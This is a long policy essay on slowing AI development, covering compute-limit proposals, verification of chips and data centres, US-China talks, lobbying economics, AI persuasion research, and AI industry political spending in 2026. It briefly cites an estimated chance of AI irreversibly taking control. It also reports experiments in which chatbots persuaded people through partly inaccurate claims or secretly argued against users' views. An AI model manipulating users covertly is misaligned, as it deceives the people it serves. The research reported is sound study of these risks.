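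The AI Futures Project wants to slow AI development itself. It proposes a temporary pause first, during which companies would have to use all their computing power to serve customers. Later they could use up to 5% to make their models more capable, with at least 70% serving customers and 25% going to safety research. They would have to publish the safety research, so that any company disguising other work as safety research would give that work away to its rivals. Those rivals include Chinese companies, so the rule would put a country at a greater disadvantage if it acted alone.

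Another option would let companies use an AI model in their research only if it had finished training at least nine months earlier. Anthropic's waiting period is 14 days. In the longer run, AI Futures Project would prefer that outside assessors estimate the danger each company poses and that the government set a maximum.

The United States' lead over China limits how low that maximum could be. In the project's example, development at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control, and regulation could reduce this to about 40% while keeping the United States ahead. These numbers are guesses. An American government that wanted a much lower risk would need China to cooperate or would have to be willing to fall behind.

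Poor security strengthens the case for slowing AI development. The project thinks American companies can't yet stop a determined government from stealing their models, so China might obtain a dangerous model soon after an American company built it. If the United States slowed down while improving its security, it could have a larger lead when the lead matters most.

Ordinary safety rules would hardly affect America's AI lead over China, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. It estimates that testing and disclosure rules like California's would add about 1% to the cost of training, and that outside audits and chip tracking would add perhaps another 1%. A tenfold American advantage in computing power would become 9.8-fold, whereas selling advanced chips to China could reduce it to about twofold. This is a good reply to people who oppose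 modest safety rules because of China but favour selling it chips. The estimate is little help in judging a pause or a speed limit, which could set the United States back by far more than 2%.

### Anthropic's two futures for 2028

In May 2026, Anthropic argued in *2028: Two scenarios for global AI leadership* that the United States and its allies should protect their lead in AI. In one scenario, they are far ahead by 2028 and democracies shape the rules for AI. In the other, China is level or ahead, authoritarian governments shape the rules, and the best models make large-scale repression easier. Anthropic wanted the US government to tighten export controls on chips and stop Chinese companies from getting round them.

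Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, disputed seven of its assumptions in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He distrusted the deadline because Amodei had written in January 2025 that the decisive technology would arrive in 2026 or 2027. He also doubted that better models would quickly change the balance of power. Armies took decades to make full use of electricity, and its greatest effects were in transport, communication and supply. If AI takes ten years to have similar effects, export controls look worse, because China will have had time to build its own chip industry.

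A commenter replied that Ding hardly considered the possibility of very rapid improvement. METR later found that AI had nearly doubled Anthropic's rate of progress, which makes that omission more serious. But the finding doesn't refute Ding's point about adoption, because an army or a factory may still take years to adopt a model that took weeks to train.

Ding also questioned whether a large American lead would make AI safer. He cited the 2013 race model, in which adding teams sometimes reduces the danger. But that result is about the number of teams, and in the same model a longer lead never makes the race less safe. He makes a stronger argument that tighter chip controls would make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety.

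The Institute for Progress, a think tank, takes the opposite view of negotiations. Its report argues that a longer lead would give the United States more time to manage the risks and more leverage in talks, according to the summary in Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. A country that is far behind has more to gain from a deal, but it may also refuse one that would keep it behind, especially if the leader has just cut off its chip supply.

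### What China has said

The Chinese government says it wants safe AI and an equal right to develop it. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 called for AI to remain under human control and for governments to test systems according to their risk. It opposed exclusive groups and technological monopolies that hold back other countries' AI, and it did not propose slowing AI development. *America First* notes that Chinese leaders have also spoken against "new historical injustices" in AI, which suggests they might object to a treaty that kept China in second place.

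Chinese researchers at Fudan University who analysed Anthropic's June proposal wrote that no state was inclined to restrict its own capabilities voluntarily. They also questioned Anthropic's standing to ask for restraint, citing a Financial Times report that the company had sent six engineers to the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, to help it use the Mythos model and design offensive cyber operations. A Chinese official could accept Anthropic's account of the risks and still object to slowing down at the request of a company that works with American intelligence.

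China's interest in a freeze also depends on where it expects to be without one. If China Daily is right and the gap is closing, a freeze would stop China from catching up. If export controls are about to push it further behind, as Ahmed reported, a freeze would protect its position. The reverse is true for the United States, so the two governments could agree to a freeze most easily if each expected to lose ground by racing, which both might believe even though they can't both be right.

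### The talks of September and November 2026

Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September 2026, two weeks after Amodei called for coordination with authoritarian governments. Volz and Metz reported that expectations of a serious accord were low because each side saw AI as decisive for its military and economic power. Axios reported that the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting incidents.

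The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but didn't describe any, as Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. That would have been the year's most specific commitment, but it did not appear in any written statement released after the talks, Voice of America reported.

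In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this in its written account. Later officials can hold each other to a written promise, but neither country has published any commitment to limit how fast it develops AI. A channel for the two governments to discuss incidents could still prevent a crisis if, for example, a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese company by accident.

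### What inspectors would have to see

A slowdown by both countries could last much longer than one by the United States alone. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States could delay development by a year or so on its own, while an international agreement could delay it by years and perhaps decades. Its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes such an agreement, in which all AI research becomes public and engineers modify data centres so that they can run existing models but not train new ones. A long slowdown would leave many chips available for a sudden race if the agreement collapsed, so the plan includes "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence.

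Verification would start with counting and locating each country's advanced chips, which inspectors could do using manufacturers' records, visits and tracking devices. The main worry is chips that the inspectors don't know about, which the project calls "dark compute".

Large data centres are hard to hide. Cottier and Bye estimated the capacity of the Inner Mongolian site mainly from the cooling equipment visible on its roofs, and they could tell from the water vapour above one building that it was running. But their estimate of 81,000 chips had a range of 36,000 to 141,000, so satellite images alone could leave tens of thousands of chips uncounted.

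How much this matters depends on the size of the training run. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, and might average 40% of that in practice. At that rate, 1,000 chips would take about a month to reach 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. A country could easily hide 1,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, released in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The whole Inner Mongolian site would need about six months to do the same, running nothing else. Inspectors would therefore have a good chance of detecting a secret attempt to train a frontier model with today's methods, but a much poorer chance of enforcing a low limit.

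They would also have to check what each known data centre was doing, since the same chips can serve customers or train a new model. For a domestic slowdown, the AI Futures Project suggests placing auditors inside the companies. For a slowdown agreed between governments, it would add devices such as network taps, which monitor the traffic between chips, because a state has more ways to deceive an inspector than a company does. This equipment isn't ready. The Institute for Progress's *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends that the United States build one fully verifiable data centre, fund research on the technology, and have its intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor computing power without anyone's permission.

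The United States and China would bear different burdens. The United States has far more data centres to open to inspectors, and its companies have more secrets that rivals want. As the leader, it would lose most if all AI research were published, although the AI Futures Project points out that it would lose less if Chinese companies were going to steal the secrets anyway. China would be letting foreign inspectors into facilities that outsiders know much less about. Military systems would be a problem for both countries. Fudan University notes that eight American companies agreed in May to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks. Foreign inspectors are unlikely to be given access to those networks.

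Tracking devices on chips would be especially awkward for China. They would mostly be on chips designed in the United States, and Astral Codex Ten recommends them partly because they would make it easier to stop people smuggling chips into China. If China accepted the devices as a way to check compliance with a treaty, it would also be helping to enforce export controls against itself. As Chinese developers switched to Huawei's chips, inspectors would learn less and less from devices built into Nvidia's.

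### Fixed ranks and the Washington Naval Treaty

In 1922 the five leading naval powers signed the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of battleships each, Japan to 315,000, and France and Italy to 175,000 each. The five countries also agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. The treaty ended a race that none of them could comfortably afford; Japan had been spending about a third of its national budget on its navy.

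Japan wanted 70% of the American tonnage but settled for 60%. American codebreakers were reading the Japanese delegation's telegrams, so the American negotiators knew Japan would accept the lower figure. In exchange for Japan's concession, the United States and Britain promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific, which made a smaller Japanese fleet more secure near home.

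Tomosaburō Katō, the navy minister who led the delegation, thought Japan would lose a building race against a much richer country. The treaty probably gave Japan more influence than it would have had after such a race. But many Japanese officers compared their 60% limit with equality and thought their country had been humiliated. After Prime Minister Osachi Hamaguchi accepted further limits in 1930, an ultranationalist shot him, and he died the next year. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the treaty, which lapsed at the end of 1936. Katō's judgement of the race still looks sound, because in 1940 Congress approved a 70% expansion of the US Navy that Japan couldn't match.

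A freeze on AI computing power would rank China far lower than the treaty ranked Japan. If the United States has nearly three-quarters of the world's capacity and China has 11%, a freeze would hold China to about 15% of the American total, though this figure is rough because the two shares come from different measures. An AI treaty could be easier for China to accept if it raised China's share on a fixed schedule or set the same capability limit for both countries. The United States would object to either option for the same reason that a leading company objects to a cap at its present level.

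The naval treaty also shifted the competition to cruisers, because it limited their size but not their number. Italy and Japan secretly built some over the weight limit. If countries couldn't improve their AI models, they would probably compete to make better use of the ones they had. According to Astral Codex Ten, China would probably do well at that because it is strong in manufacturing, robots and drones. Ding expects China to do badly because its businesses have adopted cloud computing at half the American rate. They may both be right about different parts of the economy, in which case a freeze would help China in manufacturing and the United States in office work.

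### Countries without frontier developers

Most countries are not at the frontier of AI development, so they have no lead to lose in a slowdown. They would be safer, because an AI catastrophe could reach them too, and they would have longer to prepare their laws, schools and computer systems for models built in other countries.

Countries behind the United States and China might lose the chance to catch up, but for many of them that chance was small. Europe 2031 forecasts that even if the race continues, Europe will have about 5% of the world's AI computing power in 2031, and all other countries except the United States and China will have about 11% between them. If a slowdown froze these shares, most of these countries would lose little influence compared with racing. A freeze would do more harm to the few that expected their share to grow. The Carnegie Endowment describes Gulf states offering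 energy and money to attract AI developers, and a halt to new data centres would ruin those plans.

Access to other countries' models matters more to most governments than building their own. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreigners' access to its two most advanced models, according to Fudan University. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, and they were available again on July 1, according to Lawfare. Foreign hospitals, banks and ministries had no say in the decision.

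Open-weight models offer some protection, since a government that has downloaded a model such as Kimi K3 can keep using it whatever the US or Chinese government decides. Future models would not offer this protection if a slowdown also restricted open-weight releases. Countries could reasonably ask for guaranteed access in return for accepting that restriction. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty contains a similar bargain, in which countries that gave up nuclear weapons were promised a right to peaceful nuclear technology.

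Some countries have influence despite lacking frontier developers. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwan makes most of the chips. Both would lose sales in a slowdown, but an agreement that tracked chips from the factory would need their help. Britain has gained influence through its expertise in testing, and it assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the American government.

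A bilateral agreement would also need the cooperation of any country where developers might move their chips to escape inspection. Countries such as the Gulf states or Malaysia could ask for something in exchange for letting inspectors in. Countries with no chips, factories or data centres would have much less to offer, so their safety would depend on terms negotiated by others.

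## How far does spending on persuasion change policy?

A slowdown, an antitrust exemption or a new regulator needs political support, and companies and campaigners who care about the outcome can pay to influence politicians. Christiano expected people who can pay for persuasion to spend money opposing any limit on it. A simple economic model shows why they might, and research on elections and lobbying gives some idea of how much their spending can achieve.

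### The Tullock contest

In a model the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980, two sides compete for a prize, such as the defeat of a bill. If one side spends x and the other spends y, the first wins with probability x/(x + y), its share of the total spending. Neither side gets its money back, whoever wins.

Suppose winning is worth V to each side, and the two sides spend x and y. An extra dollar from the first side raises its chance of winning by y/(x + y)², so it keeps spending until Vy/(x + y)² falls to 1, where another dollar adds only a dollar of expected benefit. The other side does the same, so they spend equal amounts. Setting y = x gives V/(4x) = 1, so each side spends V/4. Together they spend half of what winning is worth, and each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had spent a single dollar.

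Usually one side has more at stake. Suppose a company would lose $9 million if a bill passed, and a campaign group values the bill at $1 million. By the same reasoning, each side spends in proportion to its stake. The company spends $810,000, the group spends $90,000, and the company wins nine times in ten.

Now suppose a law forbids either side to spend more than 0.09. Both spend the maximum, and the odds become even.

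| | No limit | Cap of 0.09 each |
|---|---|---|
| Company's spending | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Group's spending | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Company's chance of winning | 90% | 50% |
| Company's expected gain, after spending | 7.29 | 4.41 |
| Group's expected gain, after spending | 0.01 | 0.41 |

### Who would fight a limit

The company loses 2.88 under the cap, and the group gains 0.40. The company therefore has about seven times as much at stake, and would win about 88% of the time if the two sides fought over the cap itself with no limit on spending. It has good reason to spend before the cap takes effect, because the cap might also limit its later spending on repeal.

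Share prices offer some evidence that heavy spenders lose from limits on lobbying. In 2007 the United States restricted what lobbyists could do for members of Congress and raised the penalties for breaking the rules. *How Does Lobbying Regulations Affect the Stock Prices of Firms That Lobby* found that shares in firms that lobbied fell 0.7% over three days and 1.4% over 21 days, after allowing for the wider market. A company worth $100 billion would lose $0.7 billion to $1.4 billion in value, many times what the largest companies spend on federal lobbying in a year. But the law didn't cap spending, and other news can move a share price over 21 days.

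Evening the odds isn't always an improvement. If the two stakes measured everything that mattered, defeating the bill would be worth nine times as much as passing it, and the cap would make the less valuable outcome more likely. But the stakes only measure what each side would pay for. The group may represent millions of people who would each gain a little from the bill and mostly don't donate, so their combined stake could be far larger than the company's.

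A cap on independent campaign spending would also be illegal in the United States. The Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that Congress may limit donations to candidates but not what others spend independently to support them, and in 2010 it gave corporations the same protection. New York City instead matches small donations to candidates with public money. This helps candidates with many small donors without stopping anyone from spending more.

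### What the contest leaves out

In Tullock's formula, a true argument has the same effect as a false one that cost the same amount. The formula also omits public opinion, although a company should find it harder to defeat a bill that most voters want than one they have never heard of.

Free media coverage can offset a shortage of money. If news coverage gave the campaign group the equivalent of another 0.09 in spending, and neither side changed what it spent, the group's chance of winning would rise from 10% to about 18%. A cap on paid persuasion would make free coverage more valuable, which would benefit celebrities, officeholders and owners of newspapers and social networks.

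The returns to spending may also diminish faster than the formula assumes. If each side's influence grew with the square root of its spending, the company would still outspend the group nine to one, but would have only three times the influence and win 75% of the time.

### Changing votes and choosing candidates

Campaign contact changes few votes in prominent elections. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising and found that the average effect on which candidate people chose in a general election was zero. Kalla and Broockman's own nine experiments, which provided ten times as much evidence on personal contact as all the earlier ones, also averaged zero. Advertising a few months before the vote seemed more promising, but its effect wore off by election day, according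 to Mother Jones's account of the results.

Careful targeting can make persuasion more effective. Working America, a labour organisation, ran experiments early in a campaign to find out which voters it could persuade, and those voters remained persuadable until election day. In one state, this method gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than targeting based on polls, experience and intuition, according to a brief by Kalla and Broockman (2017).

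Advertising also matters more when voters know little about the candidates. The political scientist Lynn Vavreck and two colleagues studied television advertising in more than 4,500 races from 2000 to 2018, according to The New Republic. Campaigns may advertise most where they are already popular, so one of the study's methods compared neighbouring counties in the same state that belonged to different television markets. A presidential candidate who showed 100 more advertisements than the opponent gained about 0.02 percentage points of the vote, compared with 0.08 or 0.09 for a House candidate and about 0.35 for a candidate for state treasurer.

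These results conflict less than they seem to. Few field experiments could detect an effect of 0.02 points, so an average of zero is compatible with a very small effect. Vavreck and her colleagues estimate that a vote costs about $365 in presidential races, $200 in Senate races and $125 in races for governor. A $2 million advantage in a Senate race would therefore gain about 10,000 votes, enough to decide only a close election.

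A donor who wants a particular policy may therefore do best by supporting a candidate who already favors it in a close or obscure race. The donor doesn't have to change anyone's mind about the policy, and the advertisements needn't mention it. For example, a super PAC interested in AI could gain a supporter in Congress by running advertisements about housing costs.

### Lobbying for small changes in the odds

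Richer groups don't reliably win in Washington. For *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues used interviews with lobbyists to select 98 issues at random, and followed those issues from 1999 to 2002. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the variation in success. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and existing policy was very hard to change.

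Money may still have had influence, because existing policy may already reflect years of lobbying by the richer groups, who then win whenever nothing changes. This advantage matters a great deal for AI because few binding federal rules restrict frontier developers. Companies that oppose new rules only have to block them, while advocates of a slowdown have to get something passed.

*Policy Influence and Private Returns from Lobbying in the Energy Sector* (Kang, 2015) shows how lobbying can have little effect on legislation and still be worth paying for. Kang traced 538 energy policies through the Congress of 2007 and 2008, following each from bill to bill because a proposal that fails in one bill may pass as part of another. Only 45 became law. Energy companies and their associations spent about $608 million on lobbying over the two years. Kang grouped the largest spenders into coal, oil and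 gas, nuclear and renewable coalitions, and estimated a contest model in which each coalition chose how much to spend.

Kang estimated that lobbying changed a policy's chance of passing by an average of 0.05 percentage points. Opposing lobbies cancelled out about a fifth of the direct effect. A coalition with no opposition would have had to spend at least $3 million to change a policy's chance by 1.2 points. But the average policy was worth more than $500 million to a coalition, so a 1.2-point change was worth more than $6 million. The estimated average returns on lobbying were 137% to 152%.

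The returns are less certain than the small effect on legislation. Companies don't disclose how much they spend on each policy, so Kang inferred it by assuming that they kept spending until the last dollar returned only a dollar. Kang also left environmental groups out of the contest. Even so, the same arithmetic would apply to AI. A company that expected a rule to cost it $10 billion could justify spending up to $100 million to lower the rule's chance of passing by one percentage point.

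Lobbying may have had a much larger effect on the Waxman-Markey bill of 2009 and 2010, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions and let companies trade permits. Ashwin Rode and Kyle Meng estimated what each company stood to gain or lose by comparing share prices with a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the bill would pass. Companies with more at stake spent more on lobbying, as the contest model predicts. Lobbying by expected losers was also significantly more effective than lobbying by expected winners, according to Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy*. Rode and Meng estimated that lobbying lowered the bill's chance of passing by 13 percentage points. The bill passed the House but never reached a vote in the Senate.

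If AI follows the same pattern, companies that expect to lose from a slowdown will get more for their money than those that expect to gain. One bill is too few to establish a rule, but a group defending existing policy has an advantage because it can win by stopping a bill at any stage.

### Access, the agenda and threats

Some of the money buys access to politicians. *The Market for Political Influence* cites research showing that former officials who become lobbyists are paid much more, but only until the politicians they know leave office. Their clients are apparently paying for the connection more than for general expertise. A lobbyist with access may tell a legislator something true and useful, especially about a technology that few people in Congress understand, but the legislator won't hear from people who couldn't get a meeting.

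Lobbyists can also influence which proposals politicians consider. More than 70% of the policies Kang studied never reached the floor of either chamber. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Kang (2015) adds that the mere presence of well-equipped interest groups might keep some policies off the agenda. Such policies would not appear in the data, so an estimate based on introduced proposals may understate the influence of lobbying.

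The effect of threats is even harder to measure. A group with $10 million can warn ten legislators that it will spend the money against anyone who supports a bill. If the warning deters all ten, the group spends nothing and voters see no advertisements. The evidence on advertising suggests that many legislators in safe seats have little to fear. But a politician who isn't sure may not take the risk, and seeing one colleague lose after such a campaign could sway them more than evidence about average effects.

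### How well AI persuades

AI persuasion became practical while the arguments over pacing were developing. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments on it. In these experiments, 76,977 British adults each discussed political issues with one of 19 language models, which tried to persuade them. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The average effect across the conditions tested was 9.4 points. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change.

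The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. The researchers checked 466,769 of these and rated 81% as accurate. The methods that made the models more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. In the most persuasive conditions, which had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, almost 30% of claims were inaccurate. The false claims don't seem to have caused the persuasion, since telling a model to invent information did not make it more convincing. But they didn't prevent it either, so Tullock's neglect of truth may be more realistic than it looks.

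Training a model with more computing power makes it slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that ten times as much would add 1.6 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.2. Later training mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size differed by 3.5 points.

The University of Oxford (2025) quoted Hackenburg as saying that very small, widely available models could be as persuasive as massive proprietary ones. In the experiment, the persuasive effect of a small open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B, rose from about 6 points to 9, which matched a 2024 version of GPT-4o. At every turn, the small model wrote at least twelve replies, and a second model chose the most persuasive. The second model was a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had trained on more than 56,000 conversations. A small campaign group could copy the method, but it would need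 more than a laptop and the small model.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that AI moved people 4.6 points further than elite debaters, including four world champions, and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers. Its advantage over the debaters disappeared when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a human. After 5 to 10 months, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect.

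Campaign advertising is a more useful comparison for AI persuasion in politics. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven models on 19,145 people. Conversations with AI raised support for letting illegal immigrants pay in-state college fees by 20 percentage points, while a campaign video raised it by 13.5. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least.

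Changing people's choice of candidate was harder. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes an experiment in which a chatbot favouring Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. About a third of the effect in this and similar experiments remained more than a month later, according to a summary of *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*.

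AI may be more useful for getting supporters to act than for changing opinions. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by an average of 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another. The effect on behaviour was largest among people who already agreed, and the methods that changed the most opinions were not the ones that produced the most signatures. A group trying to set the agenda could therefore use AI to get supporters to send legislators many messages without changing opponents' minds. However, signing a petition takes little effort, and legislators may pay less attention to messages once they know how easily AI can produce them.

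### Getting people to listen

Participants in all these experiments were paid, but a campaign can't usually pay millions of voters to take part. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They built a chatbot and gave it to 3,160 American voters. With some of them, it secretly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally.

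Using a secretly persuasive chatbot for eight weeks moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point in a vote on the policy, though the vote estimate was too imprecise to rule out zero. One open conversation with a persuasive chatbot moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The secret version failed partly because 40% of its users never encountered the argument, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. Those who did encounter it changed their opinions little. Users of the secret version also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to recommend it.

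The same problem affects estimates of cost. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could win a vote for $48 to $74, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. The paper assumes that chatbots would be as effective in the real world as in a survey, but that video advertisements would have only 1% of their survey effect. The median expert consulted for the paper suggested 14% for advertisements. At that rate, advertising would cost about $7 a vote, much less than AI. Newer models are more persuasive than the two tested, but finding people willing to talk to a chatbot still costs money.

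### Does cheaper persuasion help the richer side?

In the contest model, making persuasion cheaper for everyone doesn't change either side's chance of winning. If AI triples the persuasion a dollar buys for both the company and the campaign group, the company still wins nine times in ten. If only the group uses AI, its chance rises from 10% to 25%. That advantage lasts until the company starts using AI too.

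Cheaper persuasion could help small groups more by letting them enter contests they would otherwise avoid. Without a cap, the campaign group expects to gain only 0.01, so it would stay out if it first had to spend 0.02 on staff. The company could then win while spending almost nothing. If AI did the research and drafting for very little, the group could afford to take part, and the company would have to argue its case.

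Hackenburg and colleagues, who compared AI with human experts, thought persuasive AI might help small charities and activists, or might strengthen whoever can afford the best systems. The experiments so far suggest that AI will help small groups more with writing arguments than with getting people to read them. AI doesn't lower the price of a television advertisement, and it can't give a group a long friendship with a senator. Where attention and access are scarce, the richer side can still outbid the poorer one, and it can use AI too.

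AI companies have a further advantage because they supply the models that do the persuading. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if every customer had equal access, suppliers could decide which positions their models will argue for. This is a particular problem in debates about AI policy, because the suppliers are also trying to influence the outcome. The experiment on basic income suggests that a company would gain little by secretly instructing its chatbot to promote a position, and might lose customers. But the researchers who ran it warn that even a small effect could matter in a close election, and a popular chatbot has far more users than the experiment had participants.

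The people affected by a limit on AI persuasion would therefore depend on what the limit covered. Outside audits of chatbots' political answers, which Velez and colleagues think could detect secret persuasion, would mainly restrict the companies that run the chatbots. A ban on using AI to talk to voters would also restrict campaign groups that can't afford canvassers, while their richer opponents went back to hiring people.

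## What did the AI industry's political spending achieve in the United States in 2025 and 2026?

AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups ahead of the 2026 congressional elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). The largest group wanted Congress to override the states' AI laws, but Congress didn't. The industry had more success at the state level, where California and New York both weakened important safety bills before they took effect.

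### Two networks with rival backers

Leading the Future, the largest group, launched in August 2025 as a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited money if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Its model was Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes the method as building a huge fund, punishing candidates who support unwelcome regulation, and giving money to allies in both parties.

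The super PAC Leading the Future supports light regulation and preemption, meaning a national law that overrides state laws on the same subject. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) found federal filings showing $125 million in donations to its network. The money came from OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders.

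Public First formed some months later to oppose Leading the Future. Its central organisation, Public First Action, is a nonprofit that doesn't have to name its donors and passes money to three super PACs. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans. Both also support some safeguards, such as protections for children, but Public First wants stronger ones and opposes freezing state laws unless adequate federal rules replace them.

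| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main known donors | The Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and its founders | Anthropic (not for elections), Dario Amodei, and employees of several AI companies |
| Raised, by its own account | Over $140 million by April 2026 | Over $80 million by June 2026 |
| Visible in filings before the election | $125 million received | $24.3 million passed from the nonprofit to its super PACs |

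The totals in the second row come from two Axios articles, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) and *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). The $24.3 million is the sum of three transfers that Koltai lists: $15.4 million to the Democratic arm, $7.9 million to the Republican arm and $1 million to the bipartisan super PAC. It excludes the $4.3 million that the bipartisan super PAC then sent to the other two, because adding it would count some of the money twice.

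### The conditions on Anthropic's money

Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) says the group may use both donations only for public education and policy work, not to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* reported that Anthropic disclosed the restriction on its first donation only after Transformer asked about the law that bars government contractors from making political contributions. Many news organisations had assumed the money would pay for campaign advertisements. Transformer thought the confusion probably helped Public First, which looked like a match for Leading the Future without having to spend the money.

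The restricted donations could still have helped the group to campaign. A nonprofit of this kind may not make election work its primary activity, which lawyers usually take to mean that it must spend less than half its money on such work. Under that rule, every dollar of Anthropic's money spent on education would let the group spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections.

Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported that Anthropic's Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and that employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI gave more than $2 million between them. Some OpenAI employees therefore funded one network while their company's president funded the other.

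A dispute over safety rules had come to depend partly on the commercial success of two companies. As Anthropic grew, people expected its side to have more to spend, although its growth had no bearing on whether its arguments were right. Christiano wanted to break this connection between deliberation and competition. The connection also made it easy for each side to dismiss the other as a front for a commercial rival.

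### The fight over Alex Bores

The two networks' biggest contest was the June 2026 Democratic primary in New York's 12th District, in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's AI safety law, lost to Micah Lasher.

Published figures for the race differ because they count different things:

- Sledge gives $21.3 million, the amount the two networks reported spending for or against Bores.
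- Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, gives more than $8.1 million against Bores from Leading the Future and about $15 million for him from Public First. These add up to about $23 million, and the difference from Sledge's total may be due to rounding or to which affiliates each counted.
- InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, gives more than $29 million for both sides in the New York primary. That may include allied groups outside the two networks.

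According to Stan's figures, Bores's supporters accounted for about 65% of the two networks' spending but lost. In the simple contest model, a side with that share loses about one time in three, so the result is weak evidence about how much spending affects election outcomes.

Leading the Future also gained less than the result suggests, because Lasher had campaigned on AI safety too. The network kept a particular candidate out of Congress, but it didn't replace him with an opponent of regulation. Molly White, a writer who tracks technology companies' political spending, said in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) that one junior member was unlikely to have much effect on AI law. She said the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates.

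The message may have reached voters and donors as well. Bores told The Intercept that the spending had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. Public First Action said it raised $20 million in the last ten days of June, around the time of the primary, and credited a backlash against Leading the Future. The group had an interest in saying so, but the attack at least gave it an issue to raise money on.

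### Retreat to safe seats

After the primaries, both networks spent much less. The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026) reports that they spent $50.7 million on the primaries and, by late October, $8.5 million on the general election. Bores's race accounted for 42% of the primary total. Only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races, by the article's calculation.

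Leading the Future had $34 million in hand and had also routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises The Intercept's findings. A watchdog group says the routing broke disclosure rules. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group that monitors campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had underestimated how much people disliked data centres and AI systems that might take their jobs.

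The networks had already kept AI out of many of their advertisements. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that American Mission, the Republican arm of Leading the Future, spent about $372,000 on an advertisement for Chris Gober in Texas. The advertisement called him a "MAGA warrior" and did not mention AI explicitly. Think Big, the Democratic arm, praised a candidate in Utah for fighting against MAGA. Koltai found that Public First's super PACs also supported or criticised Trump depending on the audience.

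Giving money to candidates in safe seats can make sense even though it doesn't change who wins, because those candidates will be in office to remember the donation. Sledge suggested that the aim may be to "buy themselves a few friends in Congress", since a handful of members can be enough to stop a bill.

### South Carolina and the final totals

Leading the Future spent more on South Carolina's Senate race than on any other competitive general election race, supporting the Republican candidate, Darline Graham. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won.

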